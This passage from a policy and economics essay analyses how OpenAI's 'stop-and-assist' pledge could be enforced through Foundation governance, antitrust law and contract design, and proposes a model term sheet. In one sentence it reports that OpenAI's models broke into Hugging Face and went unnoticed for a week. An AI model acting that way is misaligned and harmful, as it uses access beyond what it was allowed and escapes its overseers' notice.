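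A government could avoid this error, since it answers to shareholders and workers as well as to possible victims. But it also has more ways than anyone else to abuse the right to decide. The US administration's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 over military use suggests that an official's view of which developer is "value-aligned" could depend on which one cooperates with the government.

On this reasoning, an independent trustee with its own investigators looks like the least bad choice to declare that the trigger has been met, with a court or regulator able to review its decision. This is a judgment about incentives, and no AI developer has tried the arrangement.

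### What OpenAI's foundation can do

OpenAI already has something like a trustee in the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation's special Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval for any sale of material assets and any "Deemed Liquidation Event", a category that in company charters usually includes a merger in which the shareholders lose control. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

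The Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake in the company and still control the board, as Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*. They intend this as a warning to investors, but it would be an advantage for the stop-and-assist clause, because a foundation without shares would have nothing to lose if the company stopped.

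The Foundation currently owns shares, so a stop would cost it money. If the pledger gets $12.5 billion instead of $20 billion, the Foundation's 26% share of the loss is nearly $2 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. A company that had given up its lead to a rival would probably never reach that price. Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant could bias the safety committee towards speed.

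The committee has more power to stop OpenAI from competing than to make it assist a rival. It can halt releases, which would partly take OpenAI out of the competition. Its power to halt training is less clear, but it could reasonably argue that it has this power because it oversees safety practices in "model development" as well as deployment. Nothing in the memorandum lets it order OpenAI to give a competitor chips or staff.

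The full board of the Foundation could get the company to help a rival in two ways. It could replace the company's directors, which OpenAI says it can do "at any time", with people willing to make a deal. It could also use its right to the company's research, technology and employees, free of charge, to the extent that it reasonably needs them for its mission. The Foundation's view prevails if the two disagree about what is reasonable. But any such arrangement must preserve the value of the intellectual property, which would be hard to reconcile with giving it to a competitor, so replacing the directors is the more realistic route.

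The Foundation has weaker protection against a bad deal to assist a rival than against a bad merger. Lending a rival half of OpenAI's chips for two years is not obviously a sale of assets, so the company's managers might arrange it without the Foundation's approval. They could then also drop safety conditions from the arrangement without that approval.

### Whether the directors would use these powers

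Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, all but Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, also sit on the board of the company they would supervise, according to the critical review *OpenAI Report Card*. They would have to decide as Foundation directors whether to overrule their own decisions as company directors. In 2025, Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* said the Foundation's directors "largely defer to Altman". Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who was not on the company's board.

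Investors can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. At the time of the restructuring, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors 47%. If each share carries one vote, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take about 90% of the other shares, so Microsoft alone could prevent it. Because the Foundation would choose the replacement, investors could punish directors who voted to stop and assist, but could not easily install opponents of the idea.

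Public shareholders don't have these votes yet. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*, Revell (2026) reported that Altman had put a stock market listing on hold because of safety concerns. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers would survive a listing.

Some evidence suggests that the safety committee has real authority. Kolter, its chair, testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally requested delays to a model and met no pushback. On other occasions, its requests for more data had also caused delays. Delaying one product is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving the race, but these requests show that the managers do not decide everything.

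The committee's lack of information is a bigger worry. Not For Private Gain found no public sign in September 2026 that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members are part-time. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that summer, the company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. A committee that depends on the company's reports could not have known sooner, and would find it even harder to judge how close a secretive rival was to AGI.

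The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023 showed that formal authority can give little actual control. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but according to Semafor, it blocked Altman's dismissal "by threatening to hire him" and any colleagues who wanted to follow. Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole team would cost about $25 billion. Documents cited by GeekWire show that Microsoft executives then vetted candidates for the new board by text message, and that one candidate received a "strong strong no".

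Two months later, Nadella said "we definitely don't have control" (Fortune, 2024). This was true of Microsoft's formal rights. The company took a non-voting observer's seat on the board after the crisis and gave it up in July 2024 (Groza and Oudin, 2024). Its influence in 2023 probably did not depend on a board seat.

### Evidence from biotechnology alliances

Small biotechnology companies often develop drugs with money from large pharmaceutical firms. Neither side can specify the research fully in advance, so the contracts assign decision rights, such as the right to manage clinical trials or control manufacturing. Economists have used these contracts to test theories of control.

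Josh Lerner and Robert Merges, in *The Control of Technology Alliances* (1998), analysed 200 such contracts and studied three alliances in detail to test another model by Aghion and Tirole. In that model, a research company that ought to have control may not get it because it cannot afford to buy it from its customer. As the model predicts, the smaller firm in an alliance kept more of the control rights when it had more money. The evidence on whether control depended on how far a project had progressed was more ambiguous.

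Better-funded companies might also have better science, which would help them bargain. Lerner, Hilary Shane and Alexander Tsai got around part of this problem in *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?* (2003) by looking at stock market conditions, which no single biotechnology company can influence. They studied 200 agreements signed between 1980 and 1995. When small companies struggled to raise money from the public, their agreements were more likely to give most of the control to the larger partner. Those agreements were also significantly less successful, and the parties were more likely to renegotiate them if the market recovered.

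When the pledge is triggered, the pledger could resemble a biotechnology company in a bad year, because it would have spent heavily to stay at the cutting edge and would be about to lose the prospect of future sales. The leader could then obtain control of the joint work because the pledger was desperate, even if control should have stayed with the pledger's safety team. This is an argument for assigning control before the trigger, while both companies can still raise money.

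Later work suggests a cheaper form of protection. A firm that pays for research may worry that the scientists will spend its money on their own projects. Lerner and Ulrike Malmendier examined 584 biotechnology agreements in *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* (2010) and found that when the research was hard to specify, the financing firm was more likely to have the right to end the agreement and keep broad rights to the results. The firm does not have to prove misconduct in court to use this right, but it has to pay to end the agreement, which discourages it from doing so without cause.

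A pledger might ask for a similar right to withdraw its chips and staff if the leader became careless. It could use this right without directing the leader's work or proving negligence to a judge. But the right would lose value as the leader learned what the pledger's researchers knew.

These studies cover partners with different skills, where one usually has the science and the other has the money and the sales force. None covers a company paying its closest competitor to leave the market, which competition authorities exist to prevent.

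### Competition authorities as holders of a veto

Under the Clayton Act, American authorities can ask a court to block a merger that may substantially lessen competition. Under their 2023 guidelines, they measure concentration by adding the squares of the firms' market shares, and they presume a merger is harmful if it raises this total by more than 100 points, to above 1,800. If a leader with 30% of the market bought a pledger with 20%, the total would rise by 2 × 30 × 20 = 1,200 points.

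The firms could argue that their merger would make AI safer. But courts have been reluctant to accept benefits that fall outside the market in question, and outsiders would receive most of their gain of 40 in the example as potential victims, not as customers. The firms might do better with *United States v. General Dynamics* (1974), in which the Supreme Court allowed a merger of coal producers because the acquired company had too little uncommitted coal left to compete strongly. A pledger that had already stopped training could make a similar argument about its models.

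Firms planning a large merger must notify the authorities and wait, usually for 30 days. An in-depth investigation can take a year, half of the two-year period in OpenAI's example of a trigger.

Assistance without a merger is easier to defend. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires judges to weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harms. Companies that notify the government of their venture face only single damages, instead of the usual triple, if they lose a lawsuit. But the act generally does not protect an agreement that restricts the partners' other research, so it offers very little protection for agreeing to stop competing with a rival.

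Two Supreme Court cases show how a judge might treat the agreement to stop. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding because they said low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider a defence based on the idea that competition itself was unreasonable. OpenAI's reason for the clause, that a late race would leave too little time for safety, is uncomfortably similar to the engineers' argument. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the court held that a drug company may break the law by paying a competitor to keep a cheaper version off the market. In the numerical example, a leader likewise pays its closest competitor 30 in a deal that includes the competitor's exit.

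This became a practical problem on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of the other three leading developers agreed with him within hours. Amodei wanted the US government to mediate talks on a slowdown "or at least enable" them.

The consumers filed their lawsuit over the alleged slowdown pact six days later. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs pay for AI subscriptions and argue that slower progress makes those subscriptions worth less. They trace the coordination to a July statement in which senior staff at several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. But they do not object to a company deciding by itself to slow down for safety.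 Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the developers' appeal for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies that wanted to raise prices would also like permission to coordinate and could cite safety as a respectable reason. But this is a stronger argument against a general exemption than against approval of one deal with published conditions.

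The government already has a way to give narrower approval. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence. The attorney general must first find that an agreement that restricts competition less could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this section in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. A stop-and-assist agreement would be a much larger use of it. An administration could also sponsor a deal for a developer it favoured and refuse one for a developer that had criticised it.

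Without such approval, a pledger's legally safest course is to stop alone, before discussing terms with the leader, but this would also put it in the weakest bargaining position. Its lawyers and negotiators would therefore give it opposite advice, unless the government could approve the halt and the terms of the help at the same time.

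## Which terms could be fixed in advance

A government can approve a halt and the terms of the help together only if somebody has already written the terms. Economists have designed several contracts to protect an investment that no court can verify. These contracts have the court check something simpler instead. Four could apply to the clause: an option to buy the help, a default duty combined with control over the bargaining, damages for breach, and shares in each other's success that the firms exchange beforehand.

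The calculations below apply the economists' theories to the earlier example, in which the pledger can spend $8 billion making its staff and tools ready for a rival. This preparation raises the value of cooperation from $100 billion to $112 billion. If the firms only bargain afterwards, the pledger gets $36 billion instead of $30 billion, so it loses $2 billion after paying for the preparation.

### An option to buy the help

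An option gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to trade at a price fixed in advance. To enforce it, a court has to check only whether the holder gave notice and paid and whether the other side delivered, not how close anyone is to AGI.

In Georg Nöldeke and Klaus Schmidt's 1995 version, the seller decides whether to trade. Schmitz explains that only the seller can then cause a wasteful outcome, so in this model the buyer gets the whole gain from any renegotiation. A pledger with this right would still have a reason to cut its own costs, but, as with any fixed price, it would have no reason to make its help more useful to the leader. The option rewards that kind of preparation only if it belongs to the leader, which can refuse help that isn't worth the price.

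In this example, giving the leader an option to buy the pledger's help at a fixed price doesn't lead the pledger to prepare, whatever the price. Suppose the price is 46. The leader would rather buy than race for 60 only if the pledger has prepared, because buying leaves the leader with 112 − 46 = 66 in that case and 54 otherwise. But the leader can do better by letting the option lapse and bargaining, which gives it 76 of the 112, so it never pays more than 36. After spending 8 on preparation, the pledger nets 28, compared with 30 if it spends nothing. At a price between 30 and 36, preparing raises the pledger's income by at most 6, which is less than the 8 it costs. Below 30, the leader buys whether or not the pledger has prepared, so preparing doesn't raise the pledger's income at all.

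| If the leader does not buy at 46 straight away | Pledger nets if it prepares | Pledger nets if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The option lapses and the firms bargain | 28 | 30 |
| The option stays open, and the leader can still use it if talks collapse | 38 | 30 |
| The firms can never make another deal | 38 | 20 |

The middle row applies an argument from *Buyer-Option Contracts Restored*, a paper on buyers who propose something wasteful to improve their bargaining position. The paper concludes that a buyer option is enough to produce the efficient result. If the option is still open when talks collapse, a leader facing a prepared pledger would rather buy and keep 66 than race for 60, so its threat to race is not credible. This assumes that the firms settle because they fear a collapse. If they can race and talk for as long as they like, the leader can hold out for 76, and an option that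 would leave it with 66 makes no difference.

Forbidding any later deal, as in the last row, would reward preparation. But two firms that missed a deadline would have to race even if both wanted to cooperate, and outsiders would lose an extra 40.

Evans proposes a contract in which one party sets the terms and the other has an option that never expires. The contract may also require a bond to guarantee good behaviour. If neither party can post one, Evans finds that the side with less bargaining power or higher investment costs should set the terms, other things being equal. A pledger that has had to stop would usually be the weaker side. Evans also considers bargaining with a deadline, which is closer to the two years in OpenAI's example, and finds that the efficient result is still possible if the parties can invest one after the other.

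An option lets its holder choose when to exercise it, so a leader still far from AGI might exercise it early just to get rid of a competitor. The firms would therefore still need a separate trigger. Because nobody knows who will lead, each developer would also have to grant an option to every other developer, which comes to 20 options for five developers.

### A default duty and control over the bargaining

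Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey (1994), in *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information*, accept that renegotiation will happen and try to shape it. Their contract sets a default that applies if the talks fail, and gives one party all the bargaining power. It can give that power through a penalty for delay, or through a deposit returned without interest. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a leader that had deposited $50 billion would lose about $96 million in interest for each week of delay. If the pledger loses nothing by waiting, the leader has to concede. A court would need to check only the deposit and the date of the final agreement.

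Suppose the default is a race and the pledger has all the bargaining power. The pledger then gets everything above the leader's 60, which is 52 if it has prepared and 40 if it has not. Preparing adds 12 to its payoff and costs 8, so the pledger prepares and nets 44.

The leader gets 60 however well the cooperation goes, which changes its incentives in three ways. It has no reason to prepare its systems for the pledger's staff and chips. It has more reason to race, because it keeps the whole of any improvement in its racing payoff. Spending 8 on racing brings a net gain of 3 under an equal split, but 6 here. The leader also has more reason to do its own safety work. When it expected a rescue, it skipped work costing 6, but now it does that work because it keeps the full 7 that the work adds to its racing payoff.

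A better default could restore the leader's reason to prepare. Suppose the pledger must still rent the leader some chips at a set price if talks fail, which would leave the leader with 66 and the pledger with 26. If the leader spends 8 on connecting its systems to those chips, it might add 12 to the value of full cooperation and 10 to what it gets under the default. The leader keeps that 10, which is more than the 8 it spends, so it prepares. The pledger also prepares, as long as its own work does not make the default more valuable to the leader. A default that offers only chips meets that condition better than one that includes the pledger's staff.

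Control over the bargaining would also help a pledger that has to stop for good. It would get 100 − 75 = 25 instead of 12.5. Since it could expect only 20 from racing, it would no longer gain by denying that the trigger had been met if the denial ended the talks.

Schmitz questions whether a contract can set the rules for renegotiation in advance. A take-it-or-leave-it offer works only if the party making it would walk away after a refusal, and walking away here would mean a race that neither firm wants. If that threat were credible, the firms could have written equally wasteful threats into the original contract and would not need to control the bargaining. The firms could also agree to release the deposit early, unless a third party had to consent.

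### Damages for breach

In *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment*, Edlin and Reichelstein (1995) consider parties who, under ordinary contract law, sign a simple contract with the same terms in all circumstances, invest, and renegotiate freely once they know whether trade is worthwhile. The contract can lead one party to invest efficiently if the court either orders performance or awards expectation damages. An order to perform can lead both parties to invest efficiently under a further technical condition, but damages are poorly suited to motivating both.

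The contract has to promise the right amount of trade. As Schmitz explains, a seller who has promised nothing gets only half the benefit of cutting costs, so it invests too little. A seller who has promised full delivery may have to deliver even when trade is pointless, so it invests too much. If the firms split the gains equally, an intermediate promise can lead the seller to invest the right amount. This works only for investments that lower the investor's own costs, so it does not work for the pledger's preparation.

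Damages would protect the leader's preparation better. Suppose the pledger has promised its full help for 30, which would leave the leader with 70. If the pledger races instead, the leader gets 60 and the court awards it the difference of 10. If the leader had spent 8 on preparation that added 12 to the value of the help, the award would rise by 12, to 22. This insures the leader against a breach, but it may insure the leader too fully, because the leader may then prepare for help that was never likely to be worth giving.

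To calculate these awards, a judge would have to estimate what the leader would have earned from a technology that nobody had yet built. In the SIGA case, the courts needed years to do this for a single smallpox drug. Liquidated damages, a sum agreed in advance, avoid this problem because the judge only has to check whether the pledger delivered. A pledger that must stop for good gains 17.5 if it can deny the trigger and bargain as an ordinary competitor, so the agreed sum would have to exceed 17.5 to deter this. American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum far above the harm the parties could have expected. The leader would lose 17.5 from the denial, or 27.5 if the denial led to a race, so courts would probably enforce a sum of 20 but might not enforce one that also covered the outsiders' loss of 40.

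Specifying damages in a contract can also make people perform worse. In *The Moral-Hazard Effect of Liquidated Damages*, a 2017 experiment, Hoeppner, Freund and Depoorter found that express damages clauses provoked negative reciprocity and reduced performance. An AI developer's directors might likewise come to see damages of 20 as the price of leaving the agreement.

A court order to carry out the pledge would suit some kinds of help better than others. A judge can order a company to hand over chips, but American courts do not normally order people to work for someone.

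### Shares in each other's success

Two developers could also exchange shares years before either knew which would lead. Suppose each gives the other non-voting shares worth a quarter of its profits. In a race, the leader then gets ¾ × 60 + ¼ × 20 = 50 and the pledger gets 30, so being ahead is worth 20 instead of 40. If they cooperate and split the surplus equally, they end up with 60 and 40. The pledger still charges 30 for its help, and the other 10 comes from the shares.

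Spending 8 on racing now loses the pledger 0.5. The spending raises its share of a deal by 5.5, down from 11, and it bears 6 of the cost because the leader bears a quarter through its stake. Preparation still brings the pledger 6 and now also costs it 6, so the pledger breaks even if the firms exchange stakes of a quarter and gains a little if they exchange larger ones.

The shares also reduce what a pledger loses by stopping honestly. A pledger that has to stop for good would normally do better by racing, but if the firms hold a quarter of each other, it gets 31.25 from a deal after stopping and 30 from racing. Any exchange above about 21% makes stopping better than racing. A pledger that could deny the trigger and still get a deal would do better still, with 40, so the shares reduce the temptation without removing it.

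A court can verify who owns shares more easily than almost anything else in this area. But either firm could sell its stake, bet against the other's share price, or move its most profitable work into a new company that the other does not own, so the contract would have to forbid all three. If the two companies differed greatly in value, one would also have to pay the other cash to make the exchange fair.

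Competition law is a bigger obstacle, because companies that own part of each other have less reason to compete. The Clayton Act covers purchases of shares as well as full mergers. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont over its 23% stake in General Motors, even though du Pont was a supplier, not a competitor. Owning shares in each other would also do nothing to prevent a rushed merger.

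*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested a related arrangement with AI agents in a board game. Two players had to cross coloured squares to reach a goal, and sometimes one could finish alone while the other needed its help. In one version, they could agree beforehand to hand over up to 20 points on reaching the goal, which gave the stronger player a reason to help. Across the kinds of contract tested, agreements the agents negotiated themselves could produce better joint results than ordinary trading. The software transferred the points automatically, whereas two AI developers would have to rely on each other's accounts and on the courts.

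### What people and AI agents did with these contracts

The closest test of the leader's option is Hoppe and Schmitz's experiment. A seller could pay 8 to improve a good for one buyer. Sellers invested more often when the buyer had an option to buy at 15 than when there was no contract, even if the buyer could let the option lapse and make a new offer.

A possible explanation for the difference is that a seller who has come to feel entitled to 15 may reject an offer of 3 out of anger, and a buyer who expects this will offer more. Ordinary concern for fairness would not explain it, because the buyer was equally free to set the price in both cases.

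The AI agents that Yao and colleagues tested showed no sign of this. Across all versions of their games, 5,194 sellers had to decide whether to invest in conditions where theory predicts no investment, and two invested. When asked directly what they would pay for an improved good worth $22,000, new buyer agents offered at most $1,000. All 768 sellers who faced a low offer after investing accepted it. The results hardly changed when the instructions no longer told the agents to maximize profit. Some buyers who had already played part of the game were more generous, but only 14 of 128 offered enough to cover the seller's cost.

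Yao and colleagues also let the seller, who makes the investment, name the price, which gives the seller all the bargaining power. All 192 sellers invested when there was no contract, but none of 192 did when the buyer held a renegotiable option to buy at 15. A seller that invested would have sold at 15 and kept 7 after costs, while one that didn't could ask about 10 for the basic good. The same could happen if two AI developers combined both remedies. If the pledger had all the bargaining power but the leader held an option at 46, a prepared pledger would sell at 46 and net 38, while an unprepared one could demand 40. An option price above 48 would avoid this.

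Neither experiment is a good model of a large company. Hoppe and Schmitz's participants were individuals playing once for small sums, while a board has advisers, shareholders and billions of dollars at stake. Still, a chief executive who has spent years competing with a rival could easily reject a profitable but insulting offer. The results from AI agents are more informative about firms that delegate the bargaining to software. The agents could not talk freely, build a reputation or make repeated offers, as two developers could.

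### Loose terms and grudging help

A developer could give all the help it had promised and still make sure the help was not very useful. Hart and Moore (2008) built a theory around this problem in *Contracts as Reference Points*, in which a court can enforce the letter of a contract but not its spirit. For instance, a judge can determine whether a wedding caterer served food but not how good the cake was. People who feel fairly treated are happy to do the job properly, but those who feel cheated withhold some cooperation, which Hart and Moore call shading. A pledger's engineers could shade by answering only the exact questions the leader asked, and the leader could shade by taking a week to approve each request for access.

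In their model, people judge fairness by comparing what they get with the best result the contract allowed. In the numerical example, both firms would accept any price from 20 to 40. If the contract leaves the price open, the leader feels entitled to pay 20 and the pledger to receive 40. When they settle on 30, each feels cheated of 10. Suppose each retaliates by reducing the other's payoff by 50 cents for every dollar of grievance. Each then loses 5, and the firms end up with 65 and 25 instead of 70 and 30. If they retaliated dollar for dollar, they would lose the entire surplus of 20. A price of 30 fixed in advance would cause no grievance in the model, because neither firm would have expected anything better.

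OpenAI's Charter promises assistance without mentioning a price, which probably makes such grievances more likely. The leading developer could reasonably feel entitled to free help, while OpenAI's shareholders would expect to be paid the market rate.

In *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008), Fehr, Hart and Zehnder tested the theory on 136 students in Zurich. Buyers chose between a rigid contract with one price and a flexible one with a price range, and sellers competed for the contracts in an auction. The seller's costs were then low in 80% of cases and high in the rest. Under a flexible contract, the buyer picked a price from the range. Under a rigid one, no sale took place when costs were high, because the price was too low to cover them. Finally, the seller could pay 5 to reduce the good's value to the buyer by 40.

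Selfish players would never pay 5 to hurt a buyer, so buyers should have earned more with flexible contracts, about 93 per round against 86. The results when costs were low were quite different:

| When the seller's costs were low | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | about 40 | 51 |
| Sellers who delivered normal quality | 94% | 75% |
| Buyer's average earnings | 96.8 | 78.9 |
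| Seller's average earnings | 20.4 | 29.8 |

Sellers with flexible contracts earned more but still took revenge more often. Overall, buyers earned more with the rigid contract, even though it ruled out a sale when costs were high. Fehr and colleagues conclude that competition for the contract made its terms seem legitimate, so sellers resented only bad treatment within those terms. Erlei and Reinhold (2012), in *To Choose or Not to Choose*, repeated the experiment and added a version in which buyers did not choose the type of contract. They also found that contracts act as reference points, but the pattern of shading differed substantially, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

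Fixing a price in advance may still lead firms to demand less when they reopen a deal. In *Reference Points in Renegotiations*, Bartling and Schmidt (2012) found that sellers asked for markups 45% lower when renegotiating an existing contract.

The parties have good reasons to leave some terms open. A leader that can expect 75 from racing will not voluntarily pay 30 for help that brings the total to 100, because it would keep only 70, so a fixed price can stop a worthwhile deal. Hart and Moore also consider people who judge fairness by what others receive. A pledger that agreed to 30 and later saw another developer get 50 for similar help might feel cheated. They find that in such cases it may be best to postpone the contract altogether.

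On balance, their theory favours fixing the price and leaving the tasks open, as an employment contract does. Two firms disagree completely about price, since whatever one gains the other loses, but they disagree much less about whether the leader needs chips or safety researchers. If some tasks cost the pledger much more than others, the contract can set different rates for them. However, the theory assumes that both parties have plenty of other partners to choose from when they negotiate. With only a handful of rival developers, there may be too little competition to make a price seem fair.

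### A model term sheet

The following terms combine the more promising parts of these contracts. Several developers would sign them before knowing which of them would lead, so each might later be either the pledger or the leader. No developer has adopted these terms, and the dates and amounts are illustrative.

| Item | Proposed term | Gap it closes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and judge | An independent panel with access to both firms' models rules within 30 days on whether one has a better-than-even chance of building AGI first within two years. Its ruling is final. | A court cannot check a probability, but it can check that the panel gave a ruling. | The panel may be wrong, or a firm may hide its best model. |
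| Interim duty to stop | Both firms stop training larger models for up to 90 days while they prepare to cooperate. The pledger then stays stopped for as long as the leader passes agreed safety tests. It may keep selling existing products. | The Charter does not define "stop competing" or say when the pledger may start again. | A third developer can catch up during the pause. |
| Minimum assistance | Within 14 days, the pledger supplies a set share of its chips for a year, its safety tools and any staff who volunteer. | Help starts before the firms have settled every detail. | Nobody can force the staff to do their best. |
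| Price | The leader pays 30 in its own non-voting shares, plus 10 if the pledger passed its latest readiness drill. An arbitrator prices any extra help afterwards. | The pledger knows what it will get and has a reason to prepare. | The amounts may look badly wrong by the time of the trigger. |
| Consents | Investors, cloud providers and competition authorities approve the terms before the trigger. | No one can use a veto to hold up the deal. | A new government may withdraw its approval. |
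| Changes | Both firms must agree to any change. An independent trustee must also agree if it affects the panel, the halt or the safety tests. | The firms cannot formally rewrite the deal at the public's expense. | Managers may relax the tests informally. |

The readiness drill gives the pledger a reason to prepare, which a fixed price alone would not. Schmitz notes that if a court can verify an investment, the parties can put it in the contract. A yearly drill might require the pledger's team to run its full set of safety tests on another developer's model within a week. That would make some of its preparation verifiable, though a team could practise for the drill and neglect the rest of its preparation. Any payment between 8 and 12 leaves both firms better off. With a payment of 10, the pledger nets 30 + 10 − 8 = 32 and the leader keeps 112 − 40 = 72, compared with 30 and 70 if they bargain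 and the pledger does not prepare.

The leader must owe the 40 even if it refuses the help. Otherwise it could refuse and bargain for 76, as it could with the option. The leader might now want to hide its progress from the panel, because it would get 4 more from ordinary bargaining with a prepared pledger. The pledger would get 4 less from that bargaining, so it would want the panel to find that the leader was close. The panel therefore needs to examine both firms itself rather than rely on their reports.

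An arbitrator sets the price of the extra help later, as under Lloyd's Open Form, so the work can start before the full price is known. The arbitrator can use the price already set for the minimum package as a comparison. But the more the arbitrator can change, the more room there is for the grievances that Hart and Moore describe.

Early consents should also be cheaper. An investor that would lose 5 from a halt could demand 10 for its approval at the trigger, as calculated earlier. If the trigger has a one-in-ten chance of occurring, the investor's expected loss beforehand is 0.5. A developer with several willing investors could make the waiver a condition of investing. This would not work for an investor that stood to lose 25, which the firms could not afford to compensate before or after the trigger.

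The term sheet does not settle whose values the leader should share. A panel could check whether a developer passes listed safety tests, but it would have no better way than OpenAI has to resolve a dispute like the one over military use of Anthropic's models. The term sheet also cannot guarantee that a leader that has already built AGI will pay. Placing the leader's shares with an independent holder beforehand would help, as long as courts could still enforce ownership.

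OpenAI could publish such a sheet now as an offer to any developer willing to accept the same duties. If another developer signed a binding promise to negotiate the remaining details in good faith, a Delaware judge would have the kind of agreed starting figures that decided the SIGA case. A developer sure of leading would be the hardest to persuade, because it would gain only 2 from the deal and would have to let a panel examine its best models.
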